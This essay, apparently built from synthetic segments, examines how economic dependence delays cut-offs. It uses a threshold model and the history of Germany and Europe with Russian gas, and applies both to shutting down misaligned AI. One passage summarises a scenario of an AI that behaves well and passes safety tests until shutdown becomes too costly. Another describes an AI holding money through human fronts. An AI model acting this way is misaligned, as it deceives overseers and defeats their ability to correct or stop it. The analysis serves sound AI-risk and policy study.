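# Reluctance to cut off an actor the economy depends on: Russian gas, indispensable companies and embedded AI

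## Why being needed might delay a cut-off

Economic dependence is the amount an economy or an organisation would lose if a supplier's goods or services stopped, even after using whatever substitutes it could get in time. It becomes a political problem when the supplier turns out to be an enemy, a criminal or a danger. A government can then order a cut-off, which means any deliberate end to dealings, such as an embargo, sanctions, a ban, a prosecution or the withdrawal of a product. But a cut-off also hurts the side that imposes it, and the harm grows with that side's dependence on the target. Governments in this position have often waited, or have exempted the trade whose loss would hurt them most.

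People who study AI risks have asked whether the same thing would happen with a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Before anyone was sure it was misaligned, such a system might become useful to so many people that nobody would want to be the one to switch it off.

### Money as a claim

This worry applies particularly to an AI system that has grown rich. Money is mostly a claim on other people. A bank deposit is a debt the bank owes the depositor, a share is an entry in a register, and a contract binds because a court will enforce it. Since the law does not generally treat software as an owner, an AI system would have to hold these claims through a company or a human front, and each claim would last only as long as the institution behind it honoured it. Banks can freeze accounts, and courts can void contracts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki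 and Sienicki, 2026) lists money, computation, data and infrastructure among the resources that might extend a system's reach, provided the system can use them in practice.

Cryptocurrency only partly avoids this. Whoever has the key can move the coins without a bank's permission, but a supplier of electricity or rented data centres can still refuse to accept them as payment.

Freezing an AI system's account doesn't reverse what its money has already achieved, such as research it has paid for or officials it has won over. So the size of its fortune matters less than how much it can spend before banks, courts and registries refuse to deal with it. A system that spends one billion dollars freely over a year can buy far more than one that has ten billion but whose bank freezes it all on the first day. We therefore need to estimate when those refusals would begin. Dependence on the system could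 delay them in two ways.

Being needed might delay a cut-off through late recognition or late action. Recognition is late when those with power to act are slow to believe that an actor is hostile or dangerous, which can happen because people who need the actor may read the warnings charitably. Action is late when they believe it but cannot face the economic cost of a cut-off. Sienicki and Sienicki describe intervention as a sequence of detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, and a government can stall at "understand" or at "decide". The two delays look alike from outside, since the suspect supplier carries on supplying in both cases, but they call for different remedies. Better evidence helps a government that has not yet seen the danger, but does little for one that has seen it and is deterred by the cost.

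### Influence through trade, and the dilemma of control

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) offers a theory of part of this reluctance. If a country gains by trading, its partner can threaten to take the gain away, and the threat is strongest when the country depends on the trade much more than its partner does. If a small country sells most of its exports to a large neighbour and would struggle to find other buyers, a break in trade would be a disaster for the small country but only a nuisance for the neighbour. Hirschman called this the influence effect. He also noticed that industries that depend on such trade will press their own government to stay on friendly terms with the partner, even if nobody has made a threat.

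The book received little attention at the time. The economist Barry Eichengreen finds one brief summary of it in a political science journal and hardly any citations. He also describes its recent revival under the name of geoeconomics. According to the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), the economists David Yang of Harvard and Ernest Liu of Princeton have tested Hirschman's predictions with modern data. They found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest.

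Hirschman was writing about states that arrange their trade with power in mind. An AI system would not have to threaten anyone for the same mechanism to work, because its customers could calculate what a week without it would cost them and lobby against a cut-off.

Hirschman's account leaves out the order in which things become known. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, addressed this in 1980 with the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", in the passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

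In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson attributes the second half of the dilemma to the constituencies that form around a technology and want to keep it. He also discusses an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters about fisheries, which may be more worrying for AI today. Nobody knows exactly how much fishing a stock can bear, and political pressure favours the optimistic end of the range, so fleets overfish even under laws meant to prevent it. The need for the fish distorts the estimate of the danger before anyone decides what to do about it.

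### The action threshold

How much delay should one expect? A simple rule from decision theory gives a rough idea. Let *p* be the probability that an actor is hostile, *L* the loss if it is hostile and people leave it alone, and *C* the cost of cutting it off. Leaving it alone costs *p* × *L* on average. Cutting it off costs *C* for certain. So a cut-off is the better choice when

*p* × *L* > *C*,

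or, put another way, when *p* rises above the action threshold *p\** = *C*/*L*. Weather forecasters use the same rule. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, take a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, and conclude that the user should take it whenever the forecast probability of the bad weather exceeds 10%.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose *L* is 500, in any unit, and people start with a 1% suspicion, or odds of 1 to 99. Each month brings evidence that doubles the odds. If the actor is easy to do without and *C* is 10, the threshold is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, which the odds almost reach after one month. If the economy depends on the actor and *C* is 100, the threshold is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The odds must then grow almost 25-fold, which takes about 4.6 months.

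Suppose dependence also makes people discount what they see, so that each month's evidence multiplies the odds by only 1.4. Their probability estimate then reaches 20% after about 9.5 months.

| Cost of cutting off (*C*) | Monthly growth in the odds | Months until the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | × 2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | × 2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | × 1.4 | 9.5 |
| 100, rising 10% a month | × 2 | 5.7 |
| 100, rising 10% a month | × 1.4 | never |

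Of the 9.5 months, one would have passed anyway. Another 3.6 come from the higher cost of a cut-off and are justified under the rule, since a more costly cut-off requires stronger evidence. The remaining 4.9 come from misreading the evidence and are entirely error. When these people finally act, they believe the chance of hostility is 20%, but a fair reading of the same evidence would put it at about 88%.

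In the last two rows of the table, the cost of a cut-off grows while people wait, as it would for a product that more firms build into their work every month. Observers who read the evidence correctly reach the threshold about a month later than they would if the cost were fixed. Observers who discount the evidence never reach it, because the threshold rises too and stays above their suspicion. After about seventeen months they think the actor is probably hostile, at roughly 75%, but *C* has passed *L*, so even certainty would no longer justify a cut-off.

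That result depends on holding *L* constant, which favors the pessimist's case. A system with wider reach could presumably do more harm, and if *L* grew as fast as *C*, the threshold would not move. Which way it moves depends on which of the two grows faster, and nobody has measured either for AI.

The rule also treats the choice as one to make today or never, when a government can wait and learn. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a medical version in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A doctor who suspects a disease has two thresholds, and between them it is best to run another test before treating. Waiting is even more valuable when a step is irreversible. According to *Metis AI* (2026), the economists Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping one's options open under uncertainty is valuable in itself, and Dixit and Pindyck later generalised this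 to argue that anyone making an irreversible commitment should demand a higher threshold than the expected outcome alone would suggest.

Keeping options open is sometimes a good reason to delay, depending on which step is irreversible. A developer that suspends a model can switch it back on the next week, whereas a bank that loses its licence may never reopen. But the harm from a hostile system may also be permanent, and deep dependence is hard to undo, so the value of keeping options open can equally favour stopping early.

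It can also favour growing slowly from the start. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and found that it should adopt the technology gradually. When the possible damage is proportional to the productivity gains, the society should adopt a more promising technology more slowly. Slow adoption keeps *C* low while *p* is still uncertain.

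### The argument as people make it about AI

The software entrepreneur Steve Newman wrote *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* in Second Thoughts shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and then had to take him back. Newman names four obstacles to pressing the stop button on an AI: nobody in control will want to press it, pressing it will anger everyone around them, they will put the decision off for as long as possible, and the shutdown may be much more complicated than pressing a button.

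Engineering aside, much of this depends on who bears *C*. Shareholders, staff and customers would each lose something definite, while the benefit of a shutdown is that everyone on Earth escapes an unknown chance of an unknown disaster. At OpenAI, senior employees were about to sell shares in an offer that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion, and Altman's departure would have ended the sale. So for the person who can order a shutdown, the loss may be far larger relative to the danger than it is for society. A successful shutdown also leaves no proof that it was needed. If NASA had delayed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, no explosion would have shown that the cold was dangerous.

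Newman's best example of postponement is another NASA case. As a storm approached, managers left the Artemis I moon rocket on its launch pad because moving it indoors would have set back the schedule. Their wish to avoid a delay affected how they read the forecast, and they kept persuading themselves that the predicted winds were tolerable. By the time the hurricane was beyond doubt, they could no longer move the rocket.

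One reader commented on the article that Newman had the OpenAI story backwards. The board did fire Altman, the reader argued, and people accepted the decision while they assumed he had done something bad. Support collapsed only when no such reason appeared. If so, a shutdown will hold if the people ordering it can show why it is needed. The objection is fair, and Newman himself faults the board for failing to explain itself. But the shutdown would then depend heavily on the quality of the evidence, and evidence about an AI system's aims may be technical and easy to dispute.

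Oliver Sourbut wrote *Can't we just unplug it?* after officials at Britain's Foreign Office asked whether people could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous. He describes six properties that make a system hard to unplug, one of which is dependence. He compares this to a bank that is too big to fail, meaning that its failure would cause serious collateral damage. The prospect of such damage makes unplugging less attractive. Perhaps more importantly, it gives people who would lose a livelihood or a comfort a reason to resist. Sourbut therefore asks who the "we" in his title is supposed to be. He sees the same difficulty in climate policy, where the danger is comparatively clear, and expects it to be worse where the danger is ambiguous. He also expects emotional attachment to AI systems to generate perhaps as much resistance as economic need.

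In an older version of the argument, the AI deliberately times its misbehavior. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, describes a hypothetical system that behaves helpfully because unhelpful systems get shut down. It passes every safety test and begins to pursue other goals only when so many people use it that a shutdown would be extremely costly. This is the worst possible arrangement in the threshold model, because *C* rises for months or years while the odds stay the same, and the first real evidence arrives when acting on it is already very costly. The paper also makes a more modest point that doesn't depend on scheming. Once AI systems run parts of a power grid, many people may refuse to pay even for the ability to deactivate them easily, since an easy off switch is a risk to reliability on an ordinary day.

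In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applies the argument to governments. He examines what could make states lose the ability to restrain AI development, and counts societal dependence among the political risks. As the economy, the military and daily life come to rely on AI, the most visible harms of restraint grow, even if the less visible risks of carrying on outweigh them. He rates this dependence as difficult to reverse, but considers the political influence of AI companies reversible. However, Barnett is writing about a halt to the development of new models, and he recommends letting people keep using existing ones because this limits the harm. Withdrawing a model already in service would not limit the harm in this way. That situation fits Sienicki and Sienicki's observation that an organisation can keep its legal authority over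 a system, and physical access to it, and still find intervention increasingly difficult because it has no workable alternative.

All of this is argument, and none of these writers could point to a case in which people knew an AI system was hostile but kept it running because they needed it.

### Reasons to expect less delay

A technology's benefits are a weaker reason for delay when it might kill everyone than when it threatens only a trade balance. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people cannot enjoy the benefits of something that kills them. The arithmetic in the example supports their argument. If *L* rises from 500 to 50,000 and *C* stays at 100, the threshold falls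 to 0.2%, which is below the 1% suspicion that people started with, so a government that accepted those figures would act on the first day.

It would also act against every capable model, regardless of the evidence about that particular model, and governments do not behave like this. Either they put *L* or *p* far lower, or they do not follow the rule. Yudkowsky and Soares think the obstacle is that people fail to understand the threat. If they are right, cost is a weak excuse for anyone who sees the danger, and dependence can do harm mainly by keeping people from seeing it.

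AI models are often easier to replace than gas supplies, which is another reason for optimism. A country that buys gas through a pipeline may need years to build another route, while a firm can often switch its software to a rival's model much faster. *C* counts only the loss that remains after substitution, so it can be small for any one model even if the economy depends heavily on AI. When several comparable models are on sale, the first row of the table may describe the situation better than the second. Replacement is harder when a model is embedded, meaning built into other products or working routines that would also have to change. It offers no reassurance if the suspicion extends to all the models that could take over.

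Feared costs also tend to shrink. Parson reviewed about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found Collingridge's dilemma less disabling than its starkest versions imply. Opponents of a new control typically argue that no acceptable alternative exists, and they often win the first round or two. Once engineers demonstrate methods, it becomes easier to show that the control is feasible at moderate cost. This matters for the threshold because people act on the cost they fear. If they fear a cost of 100 and the true cost is 10, they wait 3.6 months longer than necessary and learn of the mistake only after acting.

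Parson counts a pattern in which controls lag and then catch up as success only if the environment can tolerate the delay without sudden collapses. He also finds that societies have managed risks badly where the causal mechanism was new, where the harm depended on how people and politics responded, or where the technology's capabilities were diffuse and hard to define. A misaligned AI could plausibly meet all three conditions. The cost of fitting a filter to a chimney is also only loosely comparable to the cost of giving up a supplier. Europe's partial break with Russian gas is a much closer test of the latter.

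It is also not obvious that needing a system makes people overlook its faults. A firm that runs entirely on a system has a strong reason to audit it, and millions of users will come across faults that a handful of testers would miss. If this effect outweighs any tendency to overlook faults, heavy use makes the odds grow faster.

### What past cases can test

Testing whether dependence delays recognition requires looking at who believed the warnings before the break. If those who needed the supplier most believed the warnings least, despite having the same information as everyone else, that is evidence for the discount in the third row of the table. German policy towards Russian gas before 2022 is the obvious case to examine.

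To study late action, we need a case in which doubt about the actor had gone, so that any further delay must have had another cause. Europe after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine comes close. There we can measure the time from recognition to the order, the exemptions, and the wind-down period, which is the time allowed between an order to stop dealings and the date on which they must end. American dealings with the aluminium producer Rusal and the bank HSBC are also relevant, because officials drew back over what a cut-off might do to others. Where a cut-off did go ahead, we can compare the forecast cost with the actual cost. The removals of AI models from service in 2026 bear more directly on how easily customers can replace a single model.

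None of the states, companies or banks in these cases threatened everyone's survival, so we cannot tell from them whether a vastly larger *L* would have overcome the reluctance. The cases also tell us little about the kind of AI system Hendrycks and colleagues imagined, which would have a spotless history until a cut-off was needed, whereas gas exporters and banks have long histories that outsiders can study.

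## Germany and Russian gas before 2022: how warnings were read

On 22 February 2022, two days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the German government halted the certification of Nord Stream 2, a finished but unused gas pipeline under the Baltic Sea. Russia had supplied 52% of Germany's gas imports the year before, according to Bundesnetzagentur (2023), the federal network regulator. Figures for 2020 vary with the measure used. The European Commission's *DE 2022 Energy Snapshot* (2022) puts Germany's dependence on Russian gas at 65%, while *Turn down your thermostats* gives 55% of imports. By any of these figures, Germany was getting at least half its imported gas from a state that had seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014. Germany's allies had warned about this dependence for years, and the question is whether needing the gas made Germans slower to believe them.

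### Change through trade

The gas trade began as a peace policy. Soviet geologists found large gas fields in Western Siberia in the 1960s, when West Germany wanted normal relations with East Germany and therefore needed better relations with Moscow. According to New Eastern Europe (2022), Bonn saw gas imports as the foundation for those better relations. Chancellor Willy Brandt's government pursued the imports under the principle of *Wandel durch Handel*, or change through trade. In a critical summary, the Polish Sobieski Institute says German leaders extended the principle to the new Russia after 1998, expecting commerce to civilise an authoritarian state and mutual dependence to restrain it from aggression.

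People who believe this have no reason to be alarmed when their imports rise. Germany was Russia's most important gas market (Westphal 2020, *German–Russian gas relations in face of the energy transition*), so Moscow also had a lot to lose. German leaders thought the two countries needed each other about equally, unlike the small country and its large neighbour in Hirschman's case, so they could count Germany's dependence as a safeguard.

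Thirty years of steady deliveries seemed to prove them right. Then, in January 2006, a dispute between Russia and Ukraine interrupted the flow of gas. About 80% of the Russian gas bound for the EU crossed Ukraine at the time. According to *European Union energy policy integration*, Hungary lost 40% of its supply, Austria, Slovakia and Romania a third, and Poland 14%. Most Europeans still regarded Russia as a reliable partner until a worse interruption from 1 to 21 January 2009. Slovakia's government estimated the country's losses at €100 million a day.

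Berlin leaned towards reading the warnings as a sign that Ukraine was a bad place to run a pipeline through. Anyone who distrusted Moscow could equally conclude from them that Russia was willing to turn off the gas. Andreas Rinke, chief correspondent for Reuters in Berlin, defends German leaders against criticism made in hindsight in *Germany's Flawed Debate about its Russia Policy* (IP Quarterly, 2022). He reports that they worried less about Russian sales than about Ukraine's dilapidated network and the corruption in its energy sector.

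A country that sees Russia as the danger should build a terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which comes by ship from many sellers, while one that sees Ukraine as the danger should build a pipeline around Ukraine. Germany was already planning such a pipeline. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had agreed Nord Stream 1 with Vladimir Putin in 2005 and, according to Prospect's *Germany's great escape*, went straight from office to a board position with the company that would operate it. His successor, Angela Merkel, opened the pipeline in November 2011.

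German officials could hear the general warning from other Germans as well as from Poland. A 2005 research paper for the Bundestag, the federal parliament, reported the energy analyst Frank Umbach's argument that international oil and gas markets do not follow the rules of a global market economy. In *Deutschlands Energieimportabhängigkeit*, the economist Hubertus Bardt observed that Germany's own wells had met 21% of its gas needs in 2003 but only about 12% in 2012, and warned that a dominant supplier might abuse its position.

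### From Crimea to the halt

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. Merkel openly accused Putin of lying to her about it, and Rinke writes that Berlin's main politicians had few illusions left. Germany pressed the EU to impose sanctions, but they did not cover gas.

By 2014, the German government had recognised that Russia was an aggressor towards Ukraine, but it chose to spare the gas trade anyway. It did not yet see any danger to Germany's own gas supply, and only this second recognition came late. Rinke says decades of experience led the government to presume that Moscow would honour its contracts with Western Europe even during a political conflict.

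The belief persisted through a deal over gas storage. In November 2012 the chemical company BASF agreed to give the Russian state company Gazprom its German gas trading and storage business in return for shares in Siberian gas fields. Gazprom would take over all of Wingas, which had a fifth of the German market, and with it Europe's largest gas storage site, at Rehden (ICIS, *Gazprom to take full control of Germany's natural gas company WINGAS*, 2012). Germany's economy ministry reserved the right to veto the deal (The Moscow Times, *BASF, Gazprom Agree on Asset Swap*, 2012). The European Commission approved it in 2013, before Russia annexed Crimea (The Moscow Times, *Russia's Gazprom Gains Control Over Western Europe's Biggest Gas Storage Facility*).

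BASF and Gazprom called off the asset swap in December 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. DW's *BASF - Gazprom asset swap* (2015) reported that they revived it nine months later, just as they were agreeing to expand the Baltic pipeline. Gazprom signed a shareholders' agreement for the expansion, Nord Stream 2, with BASF, E.ON and three other European companies on 4 September 2015. The swap took effect at the end of that month, according to BASF (2015). Rinke recalls very little public criticism of the swap.

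For years Merkel described Nord Stream 2 as a "purely private enterprise", a phrase quoted in IP Quarterly's *Carbon Critical*. Her economy minister, Sigmar Gabriel, was less guarded in Moscow in October 2015, when, according to the Kremlin's published account, he told Putin that keeping the legal questions with German authorities would limit political interference in the project. Ministers evidently knew that the pipeline was political, but they seem to have seen the politics as an obstacle to it, coming mainly from Washington, Warsaw and Brussels.

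According to the Kiel Institute (2022), Russia's share of German gas imports rose to more than 50% in the years after the annexation of Crimea, and Germany developed no alternatives. Rinke insists that nobody planned this dependence. Dutch and German gas fields were running down, Merkel visited the Gulf, Algeria, Egypt, Angola and Azerbaijan to look for other suppliers, and the gas Germany hoped to get from Libya and Iran never arrived.

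Germany's gas stores, which can hold about a quarter of a year's consumption, were unusually low in autumn 2021. The Rehden site alone makes up a fifth of that capacity. By January 2022 the stores were 45% full, nine percentage points below a year earlier, according to Euronews (2022). *Die Bedeutung russischer Gaslieferungen*, a study by the German Economic Institute (IW), concluded that a complete stop in Russian deliveries would have caused shortages in Germany even with fuller stores. In hindsight, the low stores look like preparation for cutting off Germany's gas, but few people in Germany perceived any specific new threat from Russia at the time, according to the Hoover Institution.

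High gas prices and the Russian troops on Ukraine's border finally changed minds in Germany that winter. The day after the certification halt, OSW (2022), a Polish research institute, wrote that Germany was increasingly aware of its dependence, though OSW expected the freeze to be provisional. Germany had first cut off a part of the gas trade that it did not yet depend on. Within a week, the economy ministry told parliament that there was no need to fear concrete effects on energy supply, since the pipeline was not operating.

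### Why the warnings failed

Companies that profited from the trade lobbied hard to protect it. The best-documented example is in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, the north-eastern state where the Nord Stream pipelines come ashore. In 2021 the state government set up a climate foundation, financed mostly by the pipeline company, which helped to finish Nord Stream 2 despite the threat of American sanctions. A state parliamentary inquiry into this ended in July 2026 after more than four years, having cost €7 million and produced 8,000 pages of transcripts, according to ntv's *Untersuchungsausschuss zu Nord Stream 2 beendet* (2026).

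The most damning account is the Green member's dissenting opinion, *Sondervotum der Abgeordneten Constanze Oehlrich* (Oehlrich, 2026). It concludes that the government cleared cabinet papers with the company in advance, and that the company supplied the idea for the foundation and its draft statutes. Oehlrich writes for an opposition party, and the head of the state chancellery maintains that the inquiry turned up nothing. But some of her evidence is testimony or documents. When the committee asked the former state premier Erwin Sellering whether he had ever spoken critically about Crimea or human rights in Russia, he answered "No". The record of his talk with a Russian governor in April 2014 mentions Crimea only once, where he hopes that nobody will divert ferries to it from the German port of Sassnitz. In 2018 the staff of his successor, Manuela Schwesig, drafted a speech saying that not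 everything President Putin does is good, but Putin's name was gone from the version she delivered.

The Center for the Study of Democracy (2022) describes a similar pattern nationally, with the Kremlin cultivating opaque patronage networks to influence German energy decisions. Such lobbying can explain the zeal of particular politicians, but it explains less well why the belief was so widely shared. Umbach (2023), in *Strategische Irrtümer, Fehler und kollektive Fehlannahmen der deutschen Energiepolitik seit 2002*, finds that economists and economic journalists also largely ignored the risks to supply, and most of them had nothing to gain from Gazprom. In September 2020, weeks after the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, 67% of Germans polled opposed abandoning Nord Stream 2.

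Perhaps German leaders saw the danger and judged cheap gas to be worth the risk. Liquefied natural gas (LNG) cost significantly more than pipeline gas, and E.ON and other energy companies repeatedly turned down plans for an LNG terminal. Merkel also made Nord Stream 2 conditional on Ukraine remaining a transit country and Russia not using gas as a political weapon. A German-American agreement of July 2021 set down these conditions and later gave Berlin its basis for dropping the pipeline. Rinke takes this as evidence that Merkel's government knew very well who it was dealing with.

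The storage deal is hard to reconcile with this account, because a government that knowingly runs a risk to save money will usually still take inexpensive precautions. An LNG terminal was expensive, but blocking the sale of Rehden, or making its owner keep it reasonably full, would have cost the state very little by comparison. The ministry had reserved the right to veto the sale but let it go through. Rinke himself reports that leading figures in Merkel's governments now admit they were late to recognise the strategic importance of controlling the whole supply chain. According to *Improving Resilience in Times of Multiple Crisis*, Germany's Monopolies Commission had described LNG terminals as a backstop for security of supply. Olaf Scholz, Merkel's finance minister and later her successor, testified that he never understood why Germany had not built any (ARY News, *Former German chancellor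 Scholz testifies at Nord Stream inquiry*, 2025). Gleißner and Follert (2022), in *Die deutsche Abhängigkeit von russischem Gas*, call the state's condition "risk blindness", which seems the better description of at least the storage sale.

Rinke's main complaint is hindsight bias, in which people who know how the story ended assume that the ending was visible all along. His case is strong for 2006 and 2009, when the evidence was ambiguous because a quarrel over Ukrainian transit fit either reading. His case is much weaker after 2014. Karimi (2025) argues that the annexation of Crimea should have triggered a decisive re-evaluation, and points to increasing warnings from allies and intelligence agencies. Russia had still never cut off Germany itself, but Germany increased its exposure, when a country that was merely unsure would have had reason to hold it steady while it learned more.

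The remaining possibility is that Germans read the evidence charitably because they needed the gas. The most suggestive sign is that, according to Rinke, Berlin paid little heed to American, Polish and Ukrainian warnings because it thought those countries' own energy interests coloured them. *Away from Russian gas*, published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a think tank close to the Greens, makes the harsher claim that German governments dismissed the American warnings as interference. In a parliamentary answer summarised in the Bundestag's *Gespräche zu US-Sanktionen gegen Nord Stream 2* (2026), the present government confirms that its predecessor always tried to ward off American sanctions.

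The suspicion had some basis, since the United States had LNG to sell and Ukraine earned money from transit. But BASF and E.ON also had interests at stake, and there is little sign that ministers discounted the industry's reassurances for that reason. *Improving Resilience in Times of Multiple Crisis* describes a government that had outsourced security of supply to a small number of private gas companies. People who doubt only the sources they don't want to believe will end up with something like the discount in the threshold model.

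However, a sincere believer in change through trade would have behaved the same way whether or not Germany needed the gas. OSW even reverses the causal order, arguing that Germany underestimated its dependence because it was convinced that the two countries had common interests. The history gives this some support, since Brandt's government chose Soviet gas for diplomatic reasons before Germany relied on it. Optimism probably came first and produced the dependence. The dependence may then have helped sustain the optimism, but German history alone cannot show how much.

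### Lithuania and Poland

Lithuania once got all of its gas from Russia, but this dependence did not make it trust its supplier. Its government chartered a floating LNG terminal in 2012, two years before Russia annexed Crimea, and named it *Independence*. The ship began service at the port of Klaipėda on 27 October 2014, and by April 2022 Lithuania could announce that it no longer needed Russian gas (Letzing, 2022, *How did one European country free itself from Russian gas?*). Its view of Moscow did not soften even though it still relied heavily on Russia for other fuels. A Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung chart of 2020 data ranks Lithuania first in the EU for Russian imports as a share of available energy.

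Poland also relied heavily on Russian gas, and it distrusted the seller. The Sobieski Institute quotes a warning from 2010 that Germany was securing supplies through Nord Stream but deepening its dependence. Poland began building an LNG terminal at Świnoujście in 2011, and a pipeline from Norway with a capacity of 10 billion cubic metres a year opened in autumn 2022. Ferencik quotes Donald Tusk, a former Polish prime minister and later European Council president, who called Nord Stream 2 a mistake that ran against Europe's strategic interests. Ferencik also quotes the Kremlin, which commended Germany in July 2021 for its "steadfast loyalty" to the project.

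Rinke objects that the EU heavily subsidised the Polish and Lithuanian terminals after 2014, while its rules made state aid far more difficult for a terminal in rich, well-supplied Germany. That helps explain why Germany had no terminal, but not why beliefs differed. Both eastern projects were also under way before the annexation.

Heavy dependence therefore does not have to keep a country from recognizing a threat. It may still have an effect, though, and the comparison with Lithuania and Poland cannot rule that out, because they differed from Germany in much more than their gas supply. The Soviet Union had occupied Lithuania for decades and dominated Poland. *In the European quest for energy independence*, from the Danish research institute DIIS, traces Lithuania's policy to its experience with Russian energy after the Soviet collapse. In the invented numbers used earlier, a country that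 starts with a 10% suspicion and badly discounts the evidence, multiplying its odds by only 1.4 a month, still reaches the 20% threshold in about 2.4 months. A country that starts at 1% and reads the evidence perfectly needs 4.6 months. Lithuanians could therefore have had the same bias as Germans and still have acted years ahead of them.

Germany and the countries to its east were also looking at different evidence. In 2015 the European Commission formally accused Gazprom of charging unfair prices in five member states, including Lithuania and Poland but not Germany. German buyers who described Gazprom as a correct and punctual supplier were accurately reporting their own experience.

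It was also easier for Lithuania to stop buying Russian gas. Its terminal at Klaipėda can handle a little under 4 billion cubic metres a year, or roughly 40 terawatt-hours, which is more than the whole country uses. Germany imported about 860 terawatt-hours from Russia in 2021, some of which went on to its neighbours, and would have needed about twenty such terminals to replace it all. Banka and Keogh, in *Lithuania ahead of the curve in energy independence from Russia*, note that although some people questioned the terminal, it drew Lithuania closer to the United States, which most Lithuanian politicians regard as a guarantor of the country's territory. With less gas to replace and more to gain, even a government no more perceptive than Germany's would have found early action attractive.

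A fairer test would compare people who share a history but differ in how much they need the supplier, and Germany allows a rough version of this. The Greens opposed Nord Stream 2 although their voters heated their homes with the same gas as everyone else. The state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern promoted the pipeline harder than almost anyone, yet Oehlrich shows that Russia was only its fifth or sixth largest trading partner between 2016 and 2018, and its fifteenth in 2020. Neither fact suggests that trust in Russia simply rose with need. If dependence did distort German judgement, it probably did so mainly through the companies and politicians who expected to gain from more trade with Russia, and whom the rest of the country relied on to say whether that trade was safe.

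## Europe and Russian gas after the invasion: what was cut, when and at what cost

On 11 March 2022, fifteen days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the leaders of the EU's member states agreed at Versailles to end their dependence on Russian energy. Yet the last EU ban on Russian gas is due to take effect only in autumn 2027, more than five and a half years after the invasion. Doubts about Russia's hostility can't explain this delay, because by then the leaders already regarded Russia as a hostile supplier.

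### Coal, then oil, then gas

Governments moved fast where a cut-off would do little harm to their own economies. Within days of the invasion, the EU and its allies froze the reserves that Russia's central bank held with them. In March the EU excluded seven Russian banks from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, but spared Sberbank and Gazprombank, which handled payments for energy. It removed Sberbank in June. Gazprombank was still free of such sanctions more than a year later, according to *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023), a study of how Germany coped without Russian gas.

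Europe cut off Russian fuel later, and gas last. The gas dates below come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/261* (2026), which partly overlaps with a sanctions package of October 2025.

| What the EU banned | Decision | Start of the ban | Full months since the invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | April 2022 | 10 August 2022 | 5 |
| Crude oil by sea | June 2022 | 5 December 2022 | 9 |
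| Refined oil products | June 2022 | 5 February 2023 | 11 |
| LNG, short-term contracts | October 2025 | 25 April 2026 | 50 |
| Pipeline gas, short-term contracts | January 2026 | 17 June 2026 | 51 |
| LNG, long-term contracts | October 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 58 |
| Pipeline gas, long-term contracts | January 2026 | 30 September 2027 | 67 |

Ease of replacement explains most of this order. According to Moll and colleagues, Russia supplied 26% of Germany's coal, 34% of its oil and 55% of its gas. Coal and oil can also come by ship from many sellers, while all of Germany's gas imports came by pipeline. The same logic applies to the main exemption in the EU's oil embargo, which covered crude oil delivered by pipeline, on which landlocked Hungary, Slovakia and Czechia relied.

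LNG fits the pattern less well, because a terminal that unloads a Russian cargo one week can unload an American one the next. LNG should therefore have been the first gas to be cut. In 2022 Europe had good reason to spare it, because the world's liquefaction plants were running near their limits and Europe had to outbid Asian buyers for every extra cargo. That reason had weakened long before the EU acted in 2025.

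The order also suited Russia, which earned far more from oil than from coal. Moll and colleagues cite an estimate that the EU's oil embargo and the G7's cap on the price of Russian oil could have cut Russia's oil earnings by up to $50 billion, or about a third, if governments had introduced both straight after the invasion.

### The embargo debate in Germany

In *What if?*, Bachmann, Baqaee and seven colleagues estimated that ending all Russian energy imports at once would reduce Germany's GDP by between 0.5% and 3% in the short run. They published the paper on 7 March 2022, after ten days' work.

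Their estimate turns on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily an economy can replace one input with others when it becomes scarce. An elasticity of zero means that it can't do so at all. Let *α* be the share of spending that goes on gas, about 1% in Germany, let *g* be the fraction of the usual gas that is still available, and let *σ* be the elasticity. If labour, capital and everything else stay the same, output as a fraction of its normal level is

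*Y* = [*α* × *g*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*) + 1 − *α*]^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)).

The formula gives these losses of output:

| Elasticity of substitution | 20% less gas | 30% less gas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

In the top row, nothing can replace gas. Losing a fifth of it therefore cuts output by a fifth, even though gas is a tiny part of spending, because a fifth of the workers and machines stand idle. Moll and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original estimate, stress the difference in the next row, where an elasticity of only 0.05 cuts the loss from 20% to 2.7%, even though gas is still very hard to replace.

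With a 30% shortage, shown in the right-hand column, an elasticity of 0.05 means a catastrophe, while 0.1 means an ordinary recession. Two economists who disagreed only about this number could give the government opposite advice, and it is hard to tell which value is right before the gas stops.

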